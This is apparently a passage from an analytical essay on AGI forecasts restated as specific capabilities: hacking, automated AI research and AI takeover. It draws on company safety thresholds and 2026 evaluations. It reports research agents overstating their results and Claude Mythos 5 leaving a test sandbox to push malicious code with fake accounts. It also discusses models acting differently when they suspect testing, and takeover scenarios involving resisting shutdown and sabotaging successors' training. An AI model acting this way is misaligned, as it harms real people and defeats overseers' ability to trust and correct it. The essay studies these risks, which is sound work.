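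A forecaster can avoid the mistake by using one definition throughout, or by naming the ability expected to cause the outcome. AI companies already name such abilities in their safety policies, which set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the meaning of AGI should be settled first, but it exempts research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose, because that research can proceed without the label.

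## The reply that catastrophe needs only specific capabilities

People who expect a catastrophe from AI can answer the charge of incoherence without defending the concept of AGI. They can replace the term with the specific abilities their argument relies on and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument doesn't need the concept, unless the list of abilities has to cover nearly everything people can do, in which case the list is just another description of AGI.

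### Naming the abilities, from Bostrom to Carlsmith

Nick Bostrom specified some of the relevant capabilities in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book whose graph of intelligence Kevin Kelly objected to. Bostrom argues that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, since it might be superb at IQ puzzles and little else. He therefore lists six skills that would matter in a struggle for power: making itself more intelligent, planning strategy, influencing people, breaking into computers, inventing technology and earning money. A machine good at breaking into computers, for example, could escape from a sealed system, steal funds or take over more hardware.

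Bostrom doesn't require the machine to start with all six skills, because if it were good enough at improving itself, it could acquire the other five. His argument depends heavily on this step. In the "contingent" world that Greg Burnham describes, abilities improve only when somebody works on them. A machine that had become brilliant at designing AI would still have to work on persuasion separately, like the generalist that Steven Byrnes imagines building its own specialists.

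In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, pictures advanced AI as many separate services rather than one general machine. Each service does a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited resources. One of the services is developing new services. As AI tools take over more of that job, AI research speeds up without any single program rewriting itself. Together, the services can eventually do almost anything people want, although none of them is an AGI.

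Drexler's account supports predictions of runaway progress, but it weakens the usual story of a machine takeover. A translation service that finishes a document and stops has no long-term goal that power would serve. Drexler argues that people could have the benefits of superintelligent AI without building an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own, though he doesn't claim that nobody will build one.

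In a 2021 series of blog posts, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focused on AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He called this PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He wanted to avoid the disputes about AGI, and argued that something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century in history. PASTA wouldn't have to tell jokes or look after children, but it would still need a wide range of skills, because scientists write programs, build equipment, read each other's papers and decide which experiments are worth doing.

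The most detailed restatement is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, a philosopher who was also at Open Philanthropy, defines the dangerous systems by three properties:

- They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer great power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
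- They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.
- They have strategic awareness, meaning that their plans take reasonably accurate account of what they could do by gaining power over people.

He then breaks the forecast into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
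| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

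The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His figures are personal judgements, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable. But a critic can say which probability is wrong and by how much. For example, changing the third from 40% to 10% would reduce the total to about 1.3%. The argument doesn't include a measure of intelligence, although the phrase "some set of tasks" doesn't specify how many abilities the systems would need.

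### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies name specific abilities when they decide how carefully to handle a new model. A capability threshold is a level of a specific ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets four of them, and none mentions AGI:

- AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
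- AI that can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this sort.
- AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and cunning to carry out sabotage, if this would make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

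OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI still judged Astra by the framework's thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels", including one for harmful manipulation, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

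A model can cross one of these thresholds and fall short of another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training to synthesise a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also found the model well below its own staff at AI research. A single score for general intelligence would have hidden these differences, even though each capability calls for different precautions.

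Governments receive similar advice from the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers what "general-purpose AI" can do, what harm could result and how people can manage the risks. Assessing these doesn't require predicting when AGI will arrive.

Thresholds are not evidence that a disaster is coming, because a company can set one that no model ever crosses. They also don't guarantee that anyone will act. Anthropic separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following those measures unilaterally. But the thresholds do describe specific dangers without using the word AGI, which answers the complaint that nobody can. To see how much capability each feared outcome requires, one has to work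 through the forecasts separately.

### Large-scale cyber harm

Suppose someone predicts that AI will lead to cyberattacks severe enough to cripple a country or badly damage the world economy. The forecast needs four premises:

1. An AI system can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
2. Someone who wants to cause great damage gets the use of such a system, or the system causes the damage on its own.
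3. Defenders don't fix enough of the flaws in time.
4. The systems that stay vulnerable include some, such as power grids or payment networks, whose failure would do enormous harm.

Premise 1 follows the plain-language description of the Critical threshold in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that Astra met this threshold if it had the right tools and access. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. So the premise is already a fact rather than a forecast, and it became one while people were still arguing over whether Astra was an AGI.

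The other premises concern people and infrastructure. OpenAI puts stronger safeguards on Astra to make premise 2 less likely. Premise 3 is harder to judge because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. Suppose a network has 100 serious flaws, and its engineers have a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one flaw stays open, which may be all an attacker needs, is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But an AI system that finds the flaws first could raise the engineers' chance of fixing each one to 99.99%, which would lower the probability that any stays open to about 1%.

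This forecast requires only one narrow skill. Astra is good at many other things, and its hacking ability may well have improved along with its general programming, but a program that could only hack would be just as dangerous here. It wouldn't need its own goals if a person supplied them. Someone who denies that intelligence is a single quantity therefore has no more reason to doubt any of the four premises.

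The forecast is also less extreme than Eliezer Yudkowsky's. A cyberattack could cause many deaths by cutting off electricity or hospital services, but it's hard to see how it could kill everyone. OpenAI gives hacking its own threshold, whereas Anthropic tests its models for hacking and restricts some uses but has no separate hacking threshold among its four.

### Runaway progress from automated AI research

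I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is easy to restate, since his inference relied on only one activity, the design of machines. The modern version goes like this:

1. AI systems can do nearly all the work of AI researchers and engineers at a reasonable cost.
2. This makes AI improve much faster, even though computing power and data are limited.
3. Each improvement speeds up the next by more than the remaining problems get harder.
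4. Dangerous abilities arrive before people have learned to control them or to protect themselves from misuse.

Anthropic uses the first two premises as alternative tests for its automated research threshold. A model passes one test if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other test is whether AI's overall capabilities are improving, or will improve, at double the expected rate. For that test, automated research, and not just more staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

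Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods 3 times as efficient, which together is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, two years' progress would happen in one, so the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because progress may depend on other things too.

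That is the main objection to premise 2. If AI makes 90% of the work on a project 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% as slow as before, a 100-day project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. If AI speeds up only half the work, the project can never become more than twice as fast, however quick the AI is. *AGI is not a milestone* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, AI Snake Oil, 2025) lists several possible bottlenecks, including collecting real-world data, the cost of computing, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas.

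Premise 3 also depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the problems get harder, which nobody can work out from a definition. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster. If the problems don't get any harder, the next generations take 8 months, then about 5.3, then about 3.6, and the total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations there are. But if each generation is also 1.5 times harder to develop than the last, every one takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down. Even in the fastest case, a shortage of chips or electricity would eventually stop the process, so what matters is how far AI advances before then.

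For this forecast to come true, an AI system would need to be good at programming, mathematics, planning experiments, interpreting results and judging which ideas are promising. These skills cover much more than hacking, but a system could have all of them and still be hopeless at running a government or fixing a car. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that self-improvement will accelerate out of control, agree that definitions of AGI don't capture it. They write that we might have AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa", and they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

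Anthropic has already had to apply its threshold in a borderline case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, the company amended the prospectus for its share sale to announce that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on the Models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before, it had published a system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company's policy lets it count a doubling that it only expects.

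METR, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's unredacted August report, calculated that the company's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2 by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. So a capability threshold can have borderline cases too. But 1.97 is clearly close to 2, and everybody involved knew what further data would help settle the question. Outsiders are less able to judge the November announcement because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind it.

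Rapid progress isn't a catastrophe by itself, and premise 4 could fail if safety research sped up just as much. Anthropic says it watches AI research closely because faster research could make other threats develop very quickly. Someone who predicts a disaster from runaway progress therefore still has to say which dangerous abilities would follow.

### AI systems taking control from people

Without the word "superintelligence", Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction might read:

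1. AI systems, alone or together, can overcome people's attempts to switch them off, retrain them or contain them.
2. People give these systems enough access to act, or the systems obtain it for themselves.
3. The systems pursue aims that conflict with what people want.
4. People notice too late, or try to stop the systems and fail.

The ability described in Premise 1 is made up of a great many others. Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, spells some of them out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She tries to avoid the term AGI and proposes a different milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This milestone is directly relevant to extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also doom themselves.

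To reach it, AI systems with robots would have to keep the electricity running, repair the buildings that house their chips, and replace the chips as they wore out. Making new chips would involve mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers, etching circuits onto them and maintaining the machines that do the etching. Over time, the systems would also have to find new raw materials, cope with pollution from their own factories and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. Cotra writes that all this would take "a very broad array of very extreme capabilities", which AI clearly lacked when she wrote in early 2026. She still thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

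Forecasts that AI systems will take control therefore still depend on something like generality, partly because the physical world is so varied and partly because people would fight back. A forecaster who predicts cyberattacks can specify the skill that matters. In a struggle for control, people would influence which skills mattered by looking for whatever the machines did worst. For example, if AI systems controlled the computer networks but couldn't repair a power line, someone would cut the power.

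The forecast now depends on a long list of abilities, though, rather than a quantity of intelligence. The machines would have to be good enough at each necessary task, but nobody would need to weight the tasks or add up the scores. The abilities could also be spread over thousands of specialised systems, much as Drexler imagines, provided the systems worked together. So the arguments against a single scale don't refute this forecast. They do expose a weakness in it, because nobody can write out the full list in advance. Without knowing which abilities are missing, forecasters can't estimate with much confidence how far away the danger is.

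The list of necessary capabilities gets shorter if people give AI systems more power beforehand. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while still depending on humans for important physical work, which they might obtain by manipulation or coercion. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage requires only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, as long as people rely heavily on the systems and give them extensive access. The company's main example is an AI system used inside an AI company, which could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A system trusted this much would need only a few skills, and wouldn't need the ability to mine raw materials or persuade military officers.

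### Whether the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence"

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that two premises in the usual case for extinction risk use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, including a worthless one such as making paperclips.

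Müller and Cannon say that the prediction of catastrophe needs a machine with more of the general intelligence that people have. People can think about their goals and decide that some are not worth pursuing, so a machine with this kind of intelligence might decide to stop making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. But a machine with only that kind couldn't reflect on many questions, and Müller and Cannon see no good reason to think it could outmanoeuvre humanity. If they are right, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes the whole argument work.

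Carlsmith's restatement avoids the ambiguity by dropping the word. The question becomes whether a system could plan and be excellent at engineering, persuasion and strategy, yet still have aims that people don't share. Those skills might require some ability to reconsider a goal, since good strategists do abandon bad objectives. But they usually do so to serve some further objective, and a machine could likewise drop a poor plan for making paperclips in favour of a better one. Being able to think about right and wrong doesn't reliably make people safe either, since some of those who gained absolute power have done terrible things with it.

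Müller and Cannon could reply that a much more capable thinker would make fewer moral mistakes than we do. That may be true if there are moral truths that any good enough reasoner would discover and then act on. Philosophers have never agreed that such truths exist, and a developer would be unwise to rely on them. Still, the objection weakens arguments that treat orthogonality as proof that AI will be dangerous, because the thesis implies at most that a very capable machine could have bad aims. Carlsmith gives a separate probability to the claim that developers will find it hard to avoid building such machines, and that claim needs evidence.

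Müller and Cannon don't claim to have shown that AI is safe. They accept that people might misuse AI that has only instrumental intelligence, and that some other argument for extinction risk might succeed. Their criticism doesn't apply to the cyberattack forecast, which doesn't depend on whether the machine could have reconsidered its goals.

### Vague terms that survive the restatement

An argument that drops the term "AGI" may still rely on other vague terms. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, collected objections to the case for extinction risk in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). One objection was that some key concepts in the case are vague, including "control", "power" and "alignment with human values". She pointed out that control isn't a fixed amount that one side loses whenever the other gains. But she guessed that further work could clarify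 these concepts without endangering the argument.

Cotra's milestone is one attempt to do that. She considered forecasting when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but found this confusing, partly because it's unclear what counts as a takeover. She chose self-sufficiency instead because it is better defined and closely related to the danger. Her forecast is still vague, though not incoherent. She expects an ambiguous period when AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the few humans still involved are replaceable.

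A more damaging objection from Grace is that AI systems can be goal-directed to different degrees. People who expect AI systems to seek power often argue that there are strong economic reasons to build "goal-directed" systems. But a company may want an assistant that books a whole trip without constant instructions, and this gives it no reason to build a machine that relentlessly pursues one objective across all situations for years. If only the second kind of machine would try to take over, evidence that companies want the first kind does little to show that AI will seek power. Forecasts of AGI make the same mistake when they switch definitions halfway.

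The best way to answer the objection is to name specific behaviours, as the companies do with abilities. A developer can check whether a system hides its actions, resists correction or tries to get more access than a task requires. These are still matters of degree, but testers can record how often they happen and under what conditions.

### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism is partly an argument for restating the forecasts. They say the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate, and they expect AGI to have neither feature. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and whether a system does that depends as much on how society uses it as on the system itself. For instance, a system can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people allow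 it to run experiments on patients. Laboratory tests can't establish that it would do the job well, and by the time enough people have tried it in practice, the supposed milestone will be in the past. AI Snake Oil concludes that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for business, policy or safety.

None of the three restated forecasts depends on such an announcement. But Kapoor and Narayanan also have an objection that applies to specific abilities. They distinguish capability, which is an AI system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, which is its ability to change the environment and depends on what people connect it to. They criticise Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for combining the two in his definition of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but a system can order materials and direct experiments only if somebody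 lets it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people can keep very capable AI as a tool under human supervision, and that companies will usually have business reasons to do so.

This is a serious objection to the forecast of AI systems taking control, because it challenges the premise about access, but it has less force against the other two forecasts. A hacker's skill is largely the ability to get access that nobody granted, so this capability can be turned into power. Kapoor and Narayanan argue elsewhere that economies need decades to adopt a new technology, but a criminal gang or a government agency can use a new hacking tool as soon as it is available, without retraining a national workforce.

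In automated AI research, the people who build the systems would also be the ones granting them access. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, because their industry is lightly regulated and their staff like new technology. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills. Business incentives also protect people less well against sabotage that stays hidden for years, or harm that falls mostly on outsiders, than against failures that a company would notice and lose money on.

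Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction has become part of the thresholds. Anthropic describes its thresholds as "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage covers both capability and usage. A company that took the distinction seriously would measure its models' skills and record the permissions it had given them.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a more sweeping reply. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. The paper predicts that AI will start to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make any estimate of what it can't do "moot". This would answer most objections about bottlenecks, but only if the forecast of runaway progress is correct, so it can't also serve as evidence for that forecast.

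### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the *AI 2027* writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The statement keeps the word AGI but defines "strong AGI" as AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

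They agreed on two conditional forecasts. Until strong AGI exists, AI will broadly be a normal technology. When AI takes over one task, people will mostly move to another, and automating part of AI research will speed up the research overall only moderately, because something else will hold it back. But if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". Kapoor and Narayanan accept this because strong AGI would by definition be better than people at switching to new tasks, which removes their usual reason for expecting slow change.

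They disagree about whether this will happen. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it soon. They think that developers can't create it just by scaling up models in a laboratory, and that it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. Both sides understood the dispute, although each used a concept that some critics call meaningless. They also needed a broad concept to state it, which fits the finding that AI would need a very wide range of abilities to cause a loss of human control.

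One of their shared predictions was that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the prediction was wrong, at least if mathematics counts as science. It was too cautious even though some of the people who made it are known for expecting rapid progress.

The two sides agreed most about precautions. Both wrote that nobody had solved the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that tests often miss the failures. They wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to avoid giving any of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress could be catastrophic, whether or not they thought one was likely.

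The two sides also disagree about how long these precautions would work. Kapoor and Narayanan think that outside controls, such as limits on what AI can access, will help to manage its effects even if its training is imperfect. The *AI 2027* writers agree about weaker systems but expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The answer depends on how good AI systems become at research, hacking and deception, and on how well people can contain systems with those skills, so defining AGI would not settle it.

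## What tests and incidents show about AI research and hacking skills

Testers can count how many research tasks an AI agent finishes, or how often it attacks a computer it should have left alone, without defining AGI. Companies and outside researchers made many such counts in 2026, drawing on company records, controlled tests and accidents. The counts don't all support the same conclusion.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

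In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning an AI system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. In November, it published estimates of how often its coding agents complete a task without human help in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table gives the main figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

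| Work given to agents | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but the agents may not have improved that much. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Suppose agents always complete 55% of the easy tasks in this group and 15% of the hard ones. If 20% of the tasks were easy in March and 78% were easy in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any change in the agents' ability. Changes in the tasks could also have hidden some of the improvement,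 since OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

The grading is another weak point. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended research probably produces more uncertain outcomes than debugging does, so the figures mostly describe routine work. Agents also had help with longer jobs. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

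The gap between 79% and 25% is harder to explain by changes over time, because both figures cover the same weeks. Both jobs are part of developing AI, and a forecaster who predicts "automated AI research" would probably treat them as a single ability.

OpenAI's other figures measure activity, not results. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and more experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

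OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer, according to EconoTimes, was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These are large shares, but the survey is weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size and framing, and noted that in its own earlier research people had struggled to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

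### Two tests of original research

Developing AI also requires new ideas, and two groups have tested whether agents can supply them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. In this test, an agent must invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

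The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over ordinary training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

The human result gives this test a definite standard, but the test uses only one method from one paper. The standard is also high, because researchers mostly publish methods that worked, and plenty of human researchers with the same question and budget would have failed to find this one. The test therefore shows that agents fall well short of a successful human project, but not that they fall short of a typical researcher.

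Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tried a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use to answer them. The researchers reviewed the results and firmly rejected both.

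The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents did all the engineering and proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive. But they soon abandoned these directions because of results from poor or artificial data, and they gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day. Their AI review tools identified many of the problems that the human experts later found in the drafts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had been encouraged to use it.

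Two rejections are very little evidence about how often agents fail. If an agent had a 50% chance of satisfying the original authors, both papers would be rejected a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who led the work, are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress, so they recruited colleagues who disagreed with some of their views. The team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had stuck to their early conclusions. One reader pointed out that the test measured a model together with the software that managed its time, budget and reviews. Better software might correct some of the failures without changing the model.

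The logs are more informative than the verdicts and help reconcile these tests with OpenAI's records. OpenAI's researchers chose the research direction and gave agents well-defined jobs. In the two tests, agents had to choose the direction themselves, and they were much worse at that than at writing code. Kirgis and colleagues expect AI to speed up work where success is easy to check, such as making existing models more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress.

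### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

Even without good ideas of their own, agents could speed up progress by doing routine work so that people can test more of their ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November report on Anthropic, which estimates that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, so a year's worth of progress at the earlier rate would take between about four and nine months. METR thinks that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

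Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links:

- Better models do more of the research work.
- More research work adds to the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments gets in the way.
- More research effort produces better models.

Tom Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first link most. The most extreme view of bottlenecks holds that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The findings count against this view because the growth of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up. But computing power could still limit the acceleration to several times today's pace. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable.

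Anthropic's acceleration may have a less dramatic explanation: a one-off gain from a new kind of training, which taught models to reason step by step before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. That doubling probably came from the new training, and Anthropic's followed about a year later.

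METR has seen private information that nostalgebraist hasn't, but Anthropic redacted parts of METR's analysis, including details of the non-AI causes, so outsiders can't fully check how METR divided the credit. Later data should help show which explanation is right. After a one-off gain, progress would settle at a new steady rate. If AI is speeding up its own development, and each improvement more than offsets the growing difficulty of the work, the rate should keep rising.

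### Seven times faster at predicting code

The most dramatic recent figure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how poorly it predicts, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

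These numbers are on a logarithmic scale. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year at the older rate and rises by about 17% a year at the newer one. That is a large change, but it doesn't mean that the models are becoming intelligent seven times as fast.

Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Training a model to reason belongs to that stage, so nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic can't directly explain OpenAI's curve. Given the loss data, something must have improved in pretraining itself.

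We can't tell from the data whether AI agents were responsible. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the simplest explanation is human work. According to this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained larger models with computing power it hadn't been able to use well before. The user doesn't insist that this is true, but says METR should have considered it before more exciting explanations.

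OpenAI's records support this account of the first jump. OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, and that until June its agents ran for fewer total hours than its human staff worked. The curve had already bent in February, and the research behind a new model comes before its release. Agents could have contributed much more to the models released later in the year, but this would be hard to establish from 13 data points.

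Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability, including Epoch AI's, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers a benchmark question, but loss only measures how well it predicts existing text. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note has had less review than its usual research.

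Epoch AI found a similar split when it checked whether AI progress had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration. A straight line best fitted the fourth, which was based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers had recently been training their models. So progress can accelerate in some skills without accelerating in a closely related one.

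### Attacks on real people during tests

The hacking evidence includes several accidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave models a common security exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

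AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise, involving several models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%.

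That percentage depends heavily on the set-up. AISI had deliberately turned internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. The figure is therefore more relevant to a stolen model, or to one that a company uses internally without those safeguards. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary customer's model would do this.

The incident is weak evidence of hacking skill, because the attack didn't work. It is better evidence about whether models respect limits, which matters to the forecast that AI systems will take control. To find out why Mythos 5 attacked, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when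 asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but less often.

A simulation can't fully show how a model would treat real people, since the model may be right that the people in it aren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in a similar way about a real maintainer.

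Newer Claude models attacked less in these tests, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. This matters because a model that has learned to respect limits will probably also respect them outside a test, while one that behaves well because it suspects a test may not.

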